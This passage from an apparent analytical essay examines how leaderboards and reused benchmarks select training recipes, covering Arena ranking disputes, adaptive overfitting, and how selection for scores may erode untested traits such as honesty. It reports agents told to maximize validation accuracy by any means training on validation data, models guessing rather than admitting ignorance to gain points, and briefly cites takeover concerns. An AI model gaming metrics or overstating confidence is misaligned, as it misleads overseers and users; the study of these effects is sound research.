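LMArena denies that the gain on ArenaHard would carry over to its live rankings, since ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had already pointed to a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard results and live rankings. That correlation comes from models in general, though, and may be weaker for a model trained on Arena-style prompts. Some of the gain may also come from practice at open-ended conversation, which any good chat data would have provided. However,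 the researchers consider their estimate conservative because they did no tuning and had much less Arena data than the largest companies.

Later evidence from the operators weakens their objection. Arena (2026) reported in October that it had trained an existing image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million Arena votes together with rewards for meeting written criteria. The model rose to second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard, which is based on human votes. The experiment does not separate the effects of the votes and the criteria, and text may behave differently from images, but training on a leaderboard's data can evidently raise a model's rank on it.

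### Interests on both sides, and the rules since

Eight of the thirteen people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* work for Cohere or its research group, and Cohere's models compete on the Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study because one of their open models seemed to appear in too few battles. Cohere's private variants were part of the study, but LMArena counts nine unreleased models that it tested for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The Arena's operators also have interests, since they depend on companies to supply models, and by June 2026 their business had revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

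Some of the disagreement was about definitions. LMArena objected to the figure of about 9 percent for open models' share of the data and gave 40.9 percent instead. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, the share is 38.6 percent by Singh and colleagues' own numbers.

They also criticized how models are removed from the ranking. The operators listed 47 as retired, but 205 of the 243 models had nearly stopped appearing in battles. Removing a model can distort the ratings of those that stay, because the mix of prompts changes while the old results still count. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through, as the tasks were changing, reordered the others.

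Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as they stood in October 2026, meet some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Results for unreleased models go privately to the company, which may withdraw a model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Several variants allowed, as far as the system has capacity |
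| Retire proprietary and open models in equal proportion | No quota |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for all public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list |

Other changes address lucky scores and cases like Llama 4. Since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a model that was tested anonymously carries a "preliminary" tag until enough people have voted on it after release. A company that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if it is not. Arena completes its tests of public models and publishes the scores whatever they are. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allowed extra battles for new or leading models and let companies choose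 the standing instructions given to a public model. The October version of the policy mentions neither.

The new rules remove much of the benefit of a lucky score and make it harder to enter one model and release another. A company can still test many variants in private, keep the one that voters like best, and receive the conversations for training.

### What the votes reward

Because real gains last, it matters what makes voters choose one answer over another. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) introduced a "style control" that adjusts the ratings for the length of an answer and for its headings, bold text and lists. The idea is to add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

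P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ(s_A − s_B)))

Here s is a style measure such as length, and γ is the advantage it gives. The program estimates γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. A model that wins only by writing longer answers then gets no credit for those wins. The operators later used the same technique to correct for two other biases in battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

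In a personal blog post, ascl1u tried to predict Arena votes from the style of the answers alone. The predictions had an AUC of 0.656, meaning they ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Length mattered most, followed by bold text and the division into paragraphs. Bullet points slightly reduced the chance of winning. Style explained only about 4 percent of the variance in votes.

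The same analysis found no significant effect of sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement with the user (p = 0.72). This is weak evidence that Arena voters do not reward it, because it comes from a single informal analysis whose automatic score can easily miss subtle agreement.

The clearest evidence about accuracy comes from Arena, which operates the leaderboard. In July 2026 it extracted more than 2 million factual claims from answers in about 170,000 battles and used AI search agents to estimate whether each was true. They rated about 87 percent of the claims in ordinary chat as true. Across models, accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with popularity among voters. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points when accuracy counted for more, and Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 lost a lot. Arena suggests this is partly because a long answer full of facts can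 seem thorough and win the vote while introducing more errors.

Nearly every company's models became more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's flagship models also improved steadily in accuracy. The accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's flagship models stayed about level over the past year. The fourth premise predicts roughly this pattern for a trait that scores barely measure, because selection for votes does little to improve or worsen it. The data cannot show that competition for votes caused the pattern, and Arena checks accuracy with its own system, which makes mistakes. Arena now offers a combined ranking in which accuracy counts for 25 percent, but introduced it as an option that users must switch on.

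The effect of tuning a recipe to win votes depends on how much of the real variation between variants comes from style. Suppose style accounts for a quarter of the variance in their true ratings, and the ranking does not correct for it. Then about 9 of the 35 real points in the earlier example come from style. A company that starts each release from its previous winner would gain about 9 more style points each time, or 44 after five releases, whereas points gained by luck do not carry over to the next release. Style control prevents this for length and formatting, but not for traits left out of the formula, such as a confident tone.

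Developers can also train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Since July 2026, Arena has ranked models with reward models built from its votes, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Meta entered a version of Maverick customized for human preference but did not publish how it customized the model.

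Arena disputes that a taste for style is a flaw, since clear presentation is part of a good answer in a chat. It is concerned about style that hides errors, and a voter who does not know the subject is unlikely to notice them.

### How selection passes between secretive companies

A company can reuse the whole winning training recipe for its next model. Its rivals learn much less of that recipe, and the public record covers only a few of the ways companies learn from each other.

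The Arena itself is one channel between competing laboratories. It sends each prompt to two models, often from different companies, so competitors receive many of the same prompts, and it publishes part of its data. Direct testing is another channel. Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety evaluations on each other's public models, and Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's results had taught it about limitations in its own models. That exercise was cooperative and concerned harmful behavior, so it is not evidence that high-scoring recipes spread in the same way.

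The other channels are inferred from how the industry works, and nobody has measured how much they influence which methods the field selects. Staff moves probably pass the most information between laboratories, because an engineer who changes employers may take no code or documents but still remember which experiments worked and which failed.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Anyone with access to a rival's model can collect its answers and use them to copy its behavior without knowing how it was trained. This would also copy unintended habits, such as a tone or a tendency to guess. If distillation is common, some models may name the wrong company when asked who made them, which would add errors to Singh and colleagues' counts of private variants.

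Companies can also adjust their own training to imitate the length, layout and tone of a top-ranked model's answers, which are visible to everyone. The top place can change hands within days. Singh and colleagues note that a Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model regained the lead a day later. They infer that the companies had several variants ready. The dates fit that explanation but do not show whether either company had copied anything.

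Leaderboards could also influence training methods more slowly, through market share. A high rank may bring in customers, and their payments buy computing power for more experiments, so the company with the winning recipe can test more candidate recipes than its rivals. Price, reliability and existing contracts also affect what customers buy, and no one has published an estimate of how many sales a higher rank brings. If the effect is real, it favors the company's entire recipe, including parts that voters never noticed.

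## What repeated use of the same test sets does to the results

New votes on a leaderboard soon remove the part of a model's lead that came from lucky votes. Most benchmarks have no such correction because their test sets stay the same for years, and researchers can get a hint from every published score about which methods suit those particular examples. When they use these scores to choose later candidates, any resulting gains that do not carry over to new examples are called adaptive overfitting. If most of the field's progress were of this kind, the four-premise argument would matter much less, because the winning recipes would hardly differ from the losing ones outside the test set.

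### Why it matters who has seen the scores

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, advises researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of their work. If nobody used the test set while building a model, the model's score on n test examples will usually be within about 1/√n of its accuracy on all examples of the same kind.

Testing many models weakens this guarantee only slightly, provided their developers finished all of them before seeing any scores. For t such models, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives

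P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2t · e^(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5 percent and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(40t) / 2n )

If models are chosen without using earlier test results, 10,000 test examples are enough to estimate one model's accuracy to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. The margin is 2.3 points for a thousand models and 3.0 for a million. It grows like √(log t / n), where t is the number of models and n is the number of test examples, so a field could test an enormous number of models this way with little added error.

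The calculation fails when developers look at the scores before designing the next model. Suppose a contest has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sheets of random answers. Each sheet scores close to 50 percent. The contestant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50 percent, so that all 1,000 now score 50 percent or slightly more, and then submits a final sheet with the most common answer to each question. This sheet would score about 60 percent, compared with about 51.6 percent for the best of the 1,000 random sheets. Starting from 10,000 random sheets would raise the final score to about 79 percent. On new questions, the contestant would still score about 50 percent.

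In the worst case, the error in measured accuracy grows like √(t / n), where t is the number of models tested and n is the number of test examples. Arora and Zhang note that a test set could become nearly useless once there are more models than examples. Researchers have probably tested more than 50,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so theory alone cannot rule out that much of the apparent progress on them is overfitting.

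### The Ladder

Kaggle, a company that runs machine learning contests, uses one part of each test set for a public ranking during the contest and the rest for the final ranking. It also limits how often teams may submit. These rules protect the final ranking, but teams can still overfit to the public one.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a way of running the public ranking that reveals much less about the test set:

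1. The organizer chooses a step size η, such as 2 percentage points.
2. When a team submits a model, the organizer computes its error on the test set.
3. If this error is lower than the team's best so far by more than η, the team sees the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and it becomes the team's best.
4. Otherwise, the team sees its old best again.

The contestant with the random sheets would learn almost nothing from this ranking. On 10,000 questions, the scores of random sheets have a standard deviation of half a point, so only about one in 30,000 would beat 50 percent by 2 points, and nearly every reply would repeat the old score.

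Blum and Hardt prove that the method works by counting the possible replies. The error can fall from 100 percent to 0 in at most about 1/η steps. Anyone could therefore write down a team's whole history of replies by listing when each improvement came and what the new score was, which takes about

B = (1/η + 2) · log2(4t/η) bits

There are at most 2^B such histories, and each would lead the team to one particular next model. All the models a team could ever submit therefore belong to a list that exists before anyone draws the test set, so the formula for models finished in advance applies to the whole list. A larger η shortens the list but makes the scores coarser. With the best choice of η, the error grows like

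(log(tn) / n)^(1/3)

The guarantee now depends on the number of submissions only through a logarithm, but it is still weak for test sets of ordinary size. With 10,000 examples, the formula without its constant factor gives a bound of about 12 percentage points for 1,000 submissions and only about 13 for a million.

Blum and Hardt also made a version that does not require choosing η, because it reports a new score only if the improvement is statistically significant. They attacked both this version and Kaggle's method with submissions designed to inflate the score. Kaggle's ranking quickly became inaccurate as submissions increased, while the Ladder's error stayed small. On real submissions from a Kaggle contest about photo quality, the two rankings did not differ significantly, because the teams had overfitted very little.

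The method is weaker if one participant holds several accounts, since each account gets its own replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. A research field resembles a participant with thousands of accounts, because the teams read each other's papers. It also has no organizer to enforce the rule, and any team can download ImageNet's validation images with their labels and score as many models as it likes.

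### New test sets for old benchmarks

Since nobody controlled how often researchers reused ImageNet, the most direct check is to collect fresh images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. They took new images from the original sources, gave human labelers the original instructions, and built new test sets of 10,000 and 2,000 images. Then they tested models from about a decade of research on both the old and the new sets:

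| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on the original set | Accuracy on the new set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (before modern neural networks) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors (before modern neural networks) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |

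Every model did worse on the new images. At first sight this looks like severe overfitting, since the best ImageNet model lost about five years' worth of progress. But Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

(drop) = (adaptive overfitting) + (difference between the two kinds of images) + (luck in drawing the new set)

Luck accounts for about one point at most with 10,000 images. To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. If researchers had been overfitting, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning on the same images. The opposite happened. Across all the models, the new accuracy closely followed a straight line:

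- on ImageNet, new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2
- on CIFAR-10, new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

A model that gained one point on the old images gained 1.1 or 1.7 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models stayed almost the same.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their new images, the models' accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. Arora and Zhang find the result reassuring but note that a new test set almost always differs systematically from the old one, and that nobody can collect a new one for rare or one-time events, such as movements in stock prices. Part of the drop could also come from overfitting that affects all the neural networks equally. This seems unlikely, because the Fisher-vector model lost about as much accuracy as the best network,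 although its method dates from before researchers began tuning networks on ImageNet.

Kaggle's contests avoid the problem of slightly different images because the public and final rankings use examples from the same source. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes this result as deeply surprising, since many thousands of teams can take part in the same contest. However, Kaggle limits submissions, so its contests are a milder test of repeated use than a benchmark that anyone can use without limit for ten years.

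### Similar models

The effect may be small partly because models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) argues that a test set lasts longer if the models tested on it mostly give the same answers. Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 18 percent of the test examples, and with 10,000 examples luck would typically separate their scores by about 0.42 points. If exactly one is right on only 4 percent of the examples, luck typically separates their scores by about 0.2 points. Picking the highest score then benefits less from luck, for the same reason that similar recipes lower the effective number of candidates.

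Other researchers have suggested that each score reveals less about the test set when a task has many categories, or that researchers mostly build on papers from the past year or two and forget the rest. Arora and Zhang are skeptical of all these explanations. They object that the calculation based on similarity relies on a hard-to-verify assumption about models' mistakes on hard examples, and that nobody could really test the idea that researchers forget older papers.

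### What happens when researchers tune on the test set

The studies of old benchmarks infer overfitting from the scores of finished models. The more recent *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures it directly, using 36,000 models trained to find out how much researchers gain by breaking the rule against tuning on the test set. Researchers break this rule on GLUE as well as on ImageNet, where they tune on the validation images. BERT's developers picked the version that did best on GLUE's development set, and researchers commonly report GLUE results on that same set.

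Fregonara and colleagues used two image benchmarks and three of GLUE's language tasks, with eight models for each. They repeated the following steps 30 times for each model:

1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test examples.
2. Draw 30 settings at random, including the learning rate, the weight decay and the random seed, and train one model with each.
3. Pick the setting that does best on the validation set, and separately the one that does best on the test set.
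4. Compare the test scores of the two choices.

The difference in step 4 is the gain from tuning on the test set. It cannot be negative, because the second choice has the highest test score by definition.

| Benchmark | Both methods chose the same settings | Average gain from test-set tuning, in points (range over eight models) | Run-to-run standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simplified handwritten digits) | 40% | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 |
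| CIFAR-10 | 48% | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 25% | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 12% | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 19% | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 |

Tuning on the test set produced a statistically significant gain for all forty combinations of model and benchmark. But the gain was usually smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and on the two image benchmarks it was about half the size of that variation. The same setting was often best on both the validation set and the test set. This happened least on the language tasks, which have small test sets and noisy training.

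Test-set tuning barely changed the rankings. On three benchmarks, all eight models stayed in the same order. On the other two, one pair of adjacent models swapped places, but the best model stayed first. Fregonara and colleagues also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 settings on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The gain from test-set tuning disappeared on those images, so it came from adaptive overfitting rather than better settings.

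Run-to-run variation averages out over many runs, but the gain from tuning on the test set is always in the same direction, so comparing their sizes makes the gain look more harmless than it is. The gain also exceeds many differences between competing models. On MRPC, DeBERTa scored 86.2 percent and RoBERTa 86.0 when both were tuned properly, but RoBERTa scored 87.1 with test-set tuning. If only RoBERTa's developers had tuned on the test set, RoBERTa would have appeared to be the better model. Rankings are therefore reliable only if everyone tunes in the same way.

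The experiment also tested a case where theory predicts only mild overfitting, because random search chooses all its settings without looking at earlier scores, and 30 settings are few. If scores follow a normal curve, going from 30 independent candidates to a million would multiply the part of the winner's score that is due to luck by about 2.4, raising the average gain on CIFAR-10 from 0.12 points to about 0.3. Searches that learn from earlier scores could overfit more. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 64 datasets in which Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, overfitted more than random search, though the models it chose were slightly better on fresh data. Fregonara and colleagues say they measured one search at a time, not the reuse of a test set by a whole research community.

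A search can end with an overstated score and still have picked the best recipe. The choice matters more than the score for the field's selection among recipes. Schneider and colleagues call it overtuning when a search ends with a setting that is worse on fresh data than one it had already found. Among the sweeps they re-analyzed in which tuning could improve noticeably on the default settings, about 60 percent showed no overtuning.

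### Description length

Arora and Zhang's *Rip van Winkle's Razor* offers a more general explanation of why so much reuse does so little harm, and a way to put a number on it. The argument starts from the length of the instructions needed to reproduce a result:

1. Before anyone collects the test set, imagine a referee who turns any written description of a training method into a trained model.
2. There are about 2^k descriptions of k bits, so the referee can produce at most about 2^k models from them.
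3. All these models are fixed before the test set exists. The formula for models finished in advance therefore applies, with t = 2^k.
4. Since log t is proportional to k, the test score of every one of the models is within about √(k/n) of the truth, up to a small constant factor.
5. Researchers may have used the test set thousands of times to find their method. If k bits are enough to describe it, it is still one of the 2^k, and the limit still holds.

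The result depends on how much the imagined referee knows. A modern neural network has millions of weights, and writing them all down would make k so large that the limit would be useless. But the referee needs only the recipe for producing them, and a description of that recipe can be short if the referee is an expert.

The referee must not know too much, though. Arora and Zhang imagine someone who knew everything about the field up to the day the test set appeared and then, like Rip van Winkle, slept until today. This referee understands "train with momentum 0.9", because momentum is an old technique, but not "use batch normalization", a method from after 2012 that rescales the signals inside a network. Batch normalization may have become popular because it raised scores on ImageNet, so its name could reveal information about the test set. The description must therefore spell out the method,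 which takes about 100 bits.

Arora and Zhang wrote such a description for ResNet-152, an influential image classifier. They counted the English words in two ways and considered two versions of the referee, one of which already knows AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. AlexNet's developers had worked on data from 2010, so their recipe probably contained no information about the 2012 images.

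| How the English text is counted | Referee knows AlexNet | Referee does not know AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per letter | 426 bits, true error at most 7.39% | 729 bits, at most 8.49% |
| 10 bits per word | 556 bits, at most 7.89% | 1,032 bits, at most 9.49% |

ResNet-152 had a measured error of 4.49 percent on the 50,000 validation images, counting an answer as correct if the right category was among the model's five best guesses. With 95 percent confidence, adaptive overfitting lowered this error by at most 2.9 to 5.0 points. The limit depends on debatable counting rules, which change the length by a factor of 2.4. This rules out the worst case but does not show that overfitting was small, since by the longest count the true error could still be more than twice the measured one.

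The number of bits in the description is an upper limit on how much the recipe can reflect what researchers learned from the test set. What they learned can only affect new models through the choices written into the recipe. The recipe usually contains much less information about the test set than this limit, because many choices come from theory, other data, hardware limits or habit. These choices add bits to the description even if they had nothing to do with the test scores. For example, ResNet-152 inherited its image preparation and testing procedure from AlexNet, and the table shows that a referee who already knows AlexNet needs 303 to 476 fewer bits.

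The argument assumes that the training data are the same for everyone and do not depend on the test set. This held for ImageNet but may not hold for a language model trained on internet text. If developers collected the text after a benchmark appeared, the text may contain the answers, as seems to have happened with some SWE-bench tasks. An instruction like "train on this collection of web pages" is short, but the collection could contain any number of bits of information about the test.

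### Short prompts and one-bit feedback

Human researchers cannot forget what they know, so nobody can run Arora and Zhang's thought experiment with a real referee. AI agents make a version of it possible, because a new copy of an agent knows nothing about an earlier copy's work except what it is told. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses this to measure how much information about a validation set passes into the recipe an agent finds.

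Researchers gave Claude agents eight tasks: predicting people's incomes from census data, classifying synthetic gene data, judging the sentiment of sentences, recognizing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, modeling text, training an image generator, and predicting which of two answers people prefer. Each task had training data, a validation set for the search and a held-out set that the agents never saw. An explorer agent repeatedly changed a training script and checked the validation score, up to several hundred times. Another agent then summarized the best recipe in a prompt of at most 32 tokens, and a third agent, the reproducer, had to rebuild the model from only that prompt and the training data.

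The reproducer matched 38 of the explorer's 41 new records. The three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the short prompts left out important details. One language-modeling recipe with about 30 unusual choices could be compressed to 16 tokens without hurting performance, but performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens.

Bertran and colleagues used a generous test for a match. A result passed if it was no more than 5 percent worse than the explorer's in relative terms, which allows a drop of almost 5 points for a classifier with 94 percent accuracy. Reproducers that received an empty prompt scored 79.2 percent on the census task and 91.1 percent on sentiment. They would have passed against the best scores from a later version of the search, which were about 81.9 and 94.3 percent. The gene task is more convincing, because reproducers with empty prompts scored 61.8 percent there and the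 later search reached 74.9 percent.

In a second experiment, instead of validation scores, the explorer saw only whether each new model had beaten the best one so far. This is a stricter form of the Ladder that returns only one bit. The agents did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better, on all eight tasks.

One-bit replies give much tighter limits than short prompts. If a token can be any of 100,000 word fragments, 32 tokens can carry about 530 bits, similar to the description of ResNet-152. With 5,000 validation examples, that limits the error to about 20 points, which is nearly useless. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is loose, since real prompts use a small part of all possible token sequences. With one-bit replies, an agent that made at most 50 attempts and 7 improvements could have received only about 14 million different sequences of replies, or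 24 bits. For the five classification tasks, the resulting limits ranged from 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the differences between validation and held-out scores ranged from 0.0 to 1.9.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause overfitting, to check that compression would reveal it. They told agents to maximize validation accuracy by any means, gave them the validation examples with the answers and, on several tasks, used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. The agents soon began training on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the held-out score. Reproducers with 128-token prompts matched none of these 38 and failed to match 6 of the other 64. The prompt could include the instruction to train on the validation data, but the reproducer did not have the data.

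The agents overfitted badly because they could see the answers. Ordinary searching did not cause overfitting, even over several hundred attempts. This fits the history of ImageNet and Kaggle, but it leaves a gap because the agents had learned from the published literature, including years of research on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A reproducer that already knows what "batch normalization" means needs only those two words to use the method, which may have been discovered using the test scores. For most of the public datasets, Bertran and colleagues made the validation and held-out sets by randomly splitting the standard test data in half, so any advantage that the agents' knowledge gave them on that data would raise both scores equally and go undetected. The gene data avoid this problem because they are synthetic, and Bertran and colleagues recommend repeating the work with datasets newer than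 the agents' training.

### Fresh examples and real goals

Small adaptive overfitting means that a higher benchmark score usually reflects a higher score on new examples of the same kind. But a method can score almost as well on new examples as on the benchmark and still fall far short of what people want from a model, because the benchmark may not measure that.

Recht and colleagues' results show that pictures may have to be very similar to count as "the same kind." They followed the original instructions closely, but the models still scored 11 points lower on the new ImageNet test set because of small differences in how people selected the pictures. Photographs that users take can differ from the benchmark much more.

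Fresh examples also repeat any flaw in the scoring. Suppose the team with the science questions gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The questions have four options, and one recipe produces a model that leaves blank the 20 percent it cannot answer. A change that makes the model guess instead would raise its score by 5 points on average, on both the original questions and a fresh set, so a check for adaptive overfitting would not detect the problem. Students using the model would get wrong answers where it previously gave none. SWE-bench Pro, for example, repeated the main faults of SWE-bench Verified.

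Limiting description length doesn't prevent this. The rule "always answer, even when unsure" takes only a few words to state, so under the theory its gain is guaranteed to carry over to new questions scored the same way.

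## What selection does to properties that no benchmark measures

A model can end up always answering, even when it is unsure, without anyone wanting it to. Developers choose its training recipe for its benchmark score, and the same recipe makes the model overconfident. The fourth premise generalizes this case.

The argument for it has four steps:

1. Recipes differ in some property that bears on harm, such as how often the models they produce admit that they do not know an answer.
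2. The scores that decide which recipes survive do not count this property.
3. The winner therefore has an arbitrary amount of it, or probably less than the average candidate if the property tends to fall as scores rise.
4. Others copy the winner, so the next round of selection starts from the changed value.

A critic could object that recipes may hardly differ in the property, that developers may test for it privately and drop the recipes that fail, or that higher-scoring recipes may tend to be safer, in which case selecting for scores also improves safety.

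### Correlated response

Animal breeders who choose parents for one trait usually change other traits too. Geneticists call this a correlated response, because it comes from the correlation between the selected trait and the one that changed.

Suppose x is a recipe's benchmark score and y is the honesty of the models it produces, both measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. If the two follow normal curves and have a correlation of r, then

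y = r · x + √(1 − r²) · u

The term u is everything that affects honesty but is unrelated to the score. Choosing a recipe for its high score raises x but doesn't affect u, which averages zero, so the winner's honesty differs from the average by r times its lead in score. The best of 1,000 candidates leads by 3.24 standard deviations on average, so its honesty should shift by 3.24 × r.

For example, suppose the team asks each model questions that it cannot answer and counts how often it admits that it doesn't know. The candidates admit this 60 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

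| Correlation between score and honesty | Expected shift in the winner's honesty, in standard deviations | Winner's expected rate of admitting ignorance | Chance that the winner is less honest than the average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.62 | 76% | 3% |
| 0 | 0 | 60% | 50% |
| −0.3 | −0.97 | 50% | 84% |

Even with a weak correlation of −0.3 between score and honesty, the highest-scoring candidate would be less honest than average about five times out of six. The score would account for only 9 percent of the variance in honesty, and a plot of the candidates would show no obvious pattern.

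The number of rounds matters more than the number of candidates in each round, as it does for the scores themselves. With the same correlation of −0.3, the best of 20 candidates would lose 0.56 standard deviations of honesty, and the best of 1,000 would lose 0.97. Ten rounds of 100 candidates would lose about 7.5, if the variants differed as much in every round and the correlation stayed the same. In practice the decline would stop earlier, because the rate at which a model admits ignorance cannot fall below zero.

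Even if honesty had zero correlation with benchmark scores, it would drift at random from one round of selection to the next. In half of the possible histories, the field would end up with less honest models, although the scores never favored dishonesty.

Luck in the scores weakens the effect. In the winner's-curse example, the winner's real lead is 2.29 standard deviations, so a correlation of −0.3 between honesty and true quality would lower its honesty by 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.97 without luck.

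A more general formula does not require normal curves. Biologists use the Price equation to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, points out that it contains nothing specific to genes or living things. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relies on it to apply evolutionary reasoning to AI. For recipes it reads

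change in average honesty = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is a recipe's honesty, w is the number of new recipes that teams derive from it, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if teams copy honest recipes more often and negative if they copy them less often. Δz is the change in honesty when a team copies and adapts a recipe.

Suppose four recipes produce models that admit ignorance 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of the time, and other teams copy them zero, one, one and two times. The average falls from 65 to 57.5 percent, and the whole drop comes from the covariance term. If every team that copies a recipe also adds training that raises this rate by 5 points, the second term contributes 5 points and the average ends at 62.5 percent. Deliberate safety training can offset the effect of selection, but teams have to add it in every round.

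### Extreme scores and shared flaws

The calculation with r assumes that honesty changes with the score at the same rate at every score. The rate could be different among the highest-scoring candidates, which are the only ones that matter for selection. For most candidates, a higher score may go along with more honest answers, because better-trained models know more. Near the top, where the remaining questions are very hard, guessing may be the easiest way to gain points.

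Suppose honesty rises by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of score until the score is 2 standard deviations above average, then falls by one for each further standard deviation. The top scorer of 1,000 candidates, at 3.24, would be 0.24 standard deviations less honest than average, instead of the 1.62 more honest it would be if the rise had continued. Only about 23 of the 1,000 candidates score above 2, so the correlation between score and honesty across all of them would only drop from 0.50 to about 0.47. A researcher who measured that correlation on ordinary models would conclude that selection makes models more honest.

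The opposite limit is a property that does not vary. If every candidate learns the same bad habit from the same web text, the covariance is zero, and selection can neither strengthen nor remove the habit. Hendrycks cites a related result, Fisher's fundamental theorem, which holds that the speed of adaptation is proportional to the amount of variation. A property can also vary unnoticed because it shows only in situations that arise after release. Selection then acts on whatever accompanies the property during testing.

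The normal curve poorly describes rare traits that a model either has or lacks. The N-fold limit from counting bits applies to them instead.

### Breeding as a comparison

Writers on AI risk often discuss these questions by comparing training to evolution. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, an online essay, summarizes the best-known version. Natural selection shaped humans purely for reproductive success, yet people readily use condoms. If training works like evolution, a model may likewise end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, use the comparison in a popular book. The essay objects that training is closer to selective breeding, because developers choose the text a model sees, as breeders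 choose the conditions their animals live in.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already made this objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, written partly in response to Yudkowsky. Christiano considers natural selection a relatively weak comparison, mainly because people can shape training deliberately. He thinks animal breeding is a better one and supports a different, much more tentative conclusion. In his view, humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the current range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully continued the program, it might fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities. In the same post, he still sees a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly take power away from humanity.

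Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, answered the breeding objection in an online discussion of the book. He said that he was not a technical researcher and that the answer was his own, though probably close to MIRI's position. His main example is the tiger, whose bright orange coat is easy for a human to see against green leaves. But the animals it hunts distinguish orange from green poorly, so their eyesight put no pressure on the tiger to be less orange. Sabien argues that developers, similarly, can shape an AI system only along the dimensions they know how to test. They try many things and keep the systems that pass, and everything the tests do not constrain can vary freely.

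He also argues that breeders have an advantage that AI developers lack. A breeder starts with a dog, whose basic nature is fixed, and can change it only so much in each generation. AI developers have no such starting point. Even with this advantage, breeders have not managed to give bulldogs and pugs the desired looks without also giving them breathing problems.

The pugs' poor breathing is a correlated response in the strict sense. Breeders selected for a flat face, and the breathing problems came with it because the two have the same anatomical cause. In the tiger example, the untested trait has no link to the tested one, and nothing in the selection process restrains it. Darwin made a similar observation about breeders in *On the Origin of Species*: "Man can act only on external and visible characters."

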